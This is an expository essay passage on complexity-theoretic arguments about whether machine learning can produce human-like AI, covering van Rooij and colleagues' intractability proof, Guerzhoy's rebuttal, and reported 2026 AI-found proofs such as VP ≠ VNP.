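Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw error-free samples of situations and how people behave in them, and who can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer must find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a method that always does this efficiently would also solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some short program fits given data perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. If NP-hard problems have no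 efficient randomised algorithms, no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers face an even harder task, because their data are worse and their aims are higher.

Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every permitted distribution of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, or a narrow family of them, and the proof does not show that data from people resemble its hard data, which come from an encoding of NP-hard problems.

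If people always gave the same response, whatever the situation, one example would be enough to learn their behaviour, yet the general problem would still be NP-hard because it includes all the other distributions. A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to use some fact about people that rules out such easy cases, and this proof uses none. The favourable conditions do not help, since they concern everything except the choice of distribution.

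Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour, and it would have to account for the biases built into each learning method, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. The cryptographic results on learning have a similar limitation, because their hard cases contain random secrets.

The theorem thus supports the conclusion that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn every behaviour that a short program could produce. It does not show whether human behaviour is among the learnable cases, which depends on people and their data.

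### After the proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP, among other results, with computer-checkable proofs. None of this contradicts a bound on a circuit class. Those bounds concern infinitely many inputs, and a proof of one theorem is a single finite text, so the bounds do not limit which individual proofs a system can find or how long it needs to find them.

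The systems also did not have to find these proofs in one pass. A model that writes a long chain of thought can perform many consecutive steps and discard failed attempts, and a proof checker can reliably test the proofs so that the model does not have to do so internally. In any standard proof system, deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete when the length is written in unary. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can do this for every statement, but an efficient method can still succeed on many statements that interest mathematicians, as human mathematicians do.

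The results refute the stronger reading of Sikka and Sikka's theorem, in which the amount of computation in one pass limits the whole agent. No known general method for finding proofs runs within n³ steps, so on that reading an agent's attempt at a major open problem should at best be right by accident, and other agents should be unable to confirm it. But a long proof that passes a check at every step is not right by accident. That reading wrongly applies a bound for a single pass to a system that makes many passes and runs other programs.

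Van Rooij and colleagues' claim is harder to test this way, because proving theorems is only one human ability and a system could excel at it without otherwise behaving like a person. But the proofs do show that learning from data can produce systems that solve problems at the level of research mathematicians. We can therefore reject any argument that learning cannot produce human-like behaviour in general if the same argument would also rule out these systems.

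The safety argument about written reasoning fits the events well, since the models reasoned at length. But success with a long chain of reasoning doesn't show how much of it was necessary. Finding out would require testing the same model with a shorter chain or none, and repeating the test for each new model, as the difference between Opus 4.5 and Astra shows.
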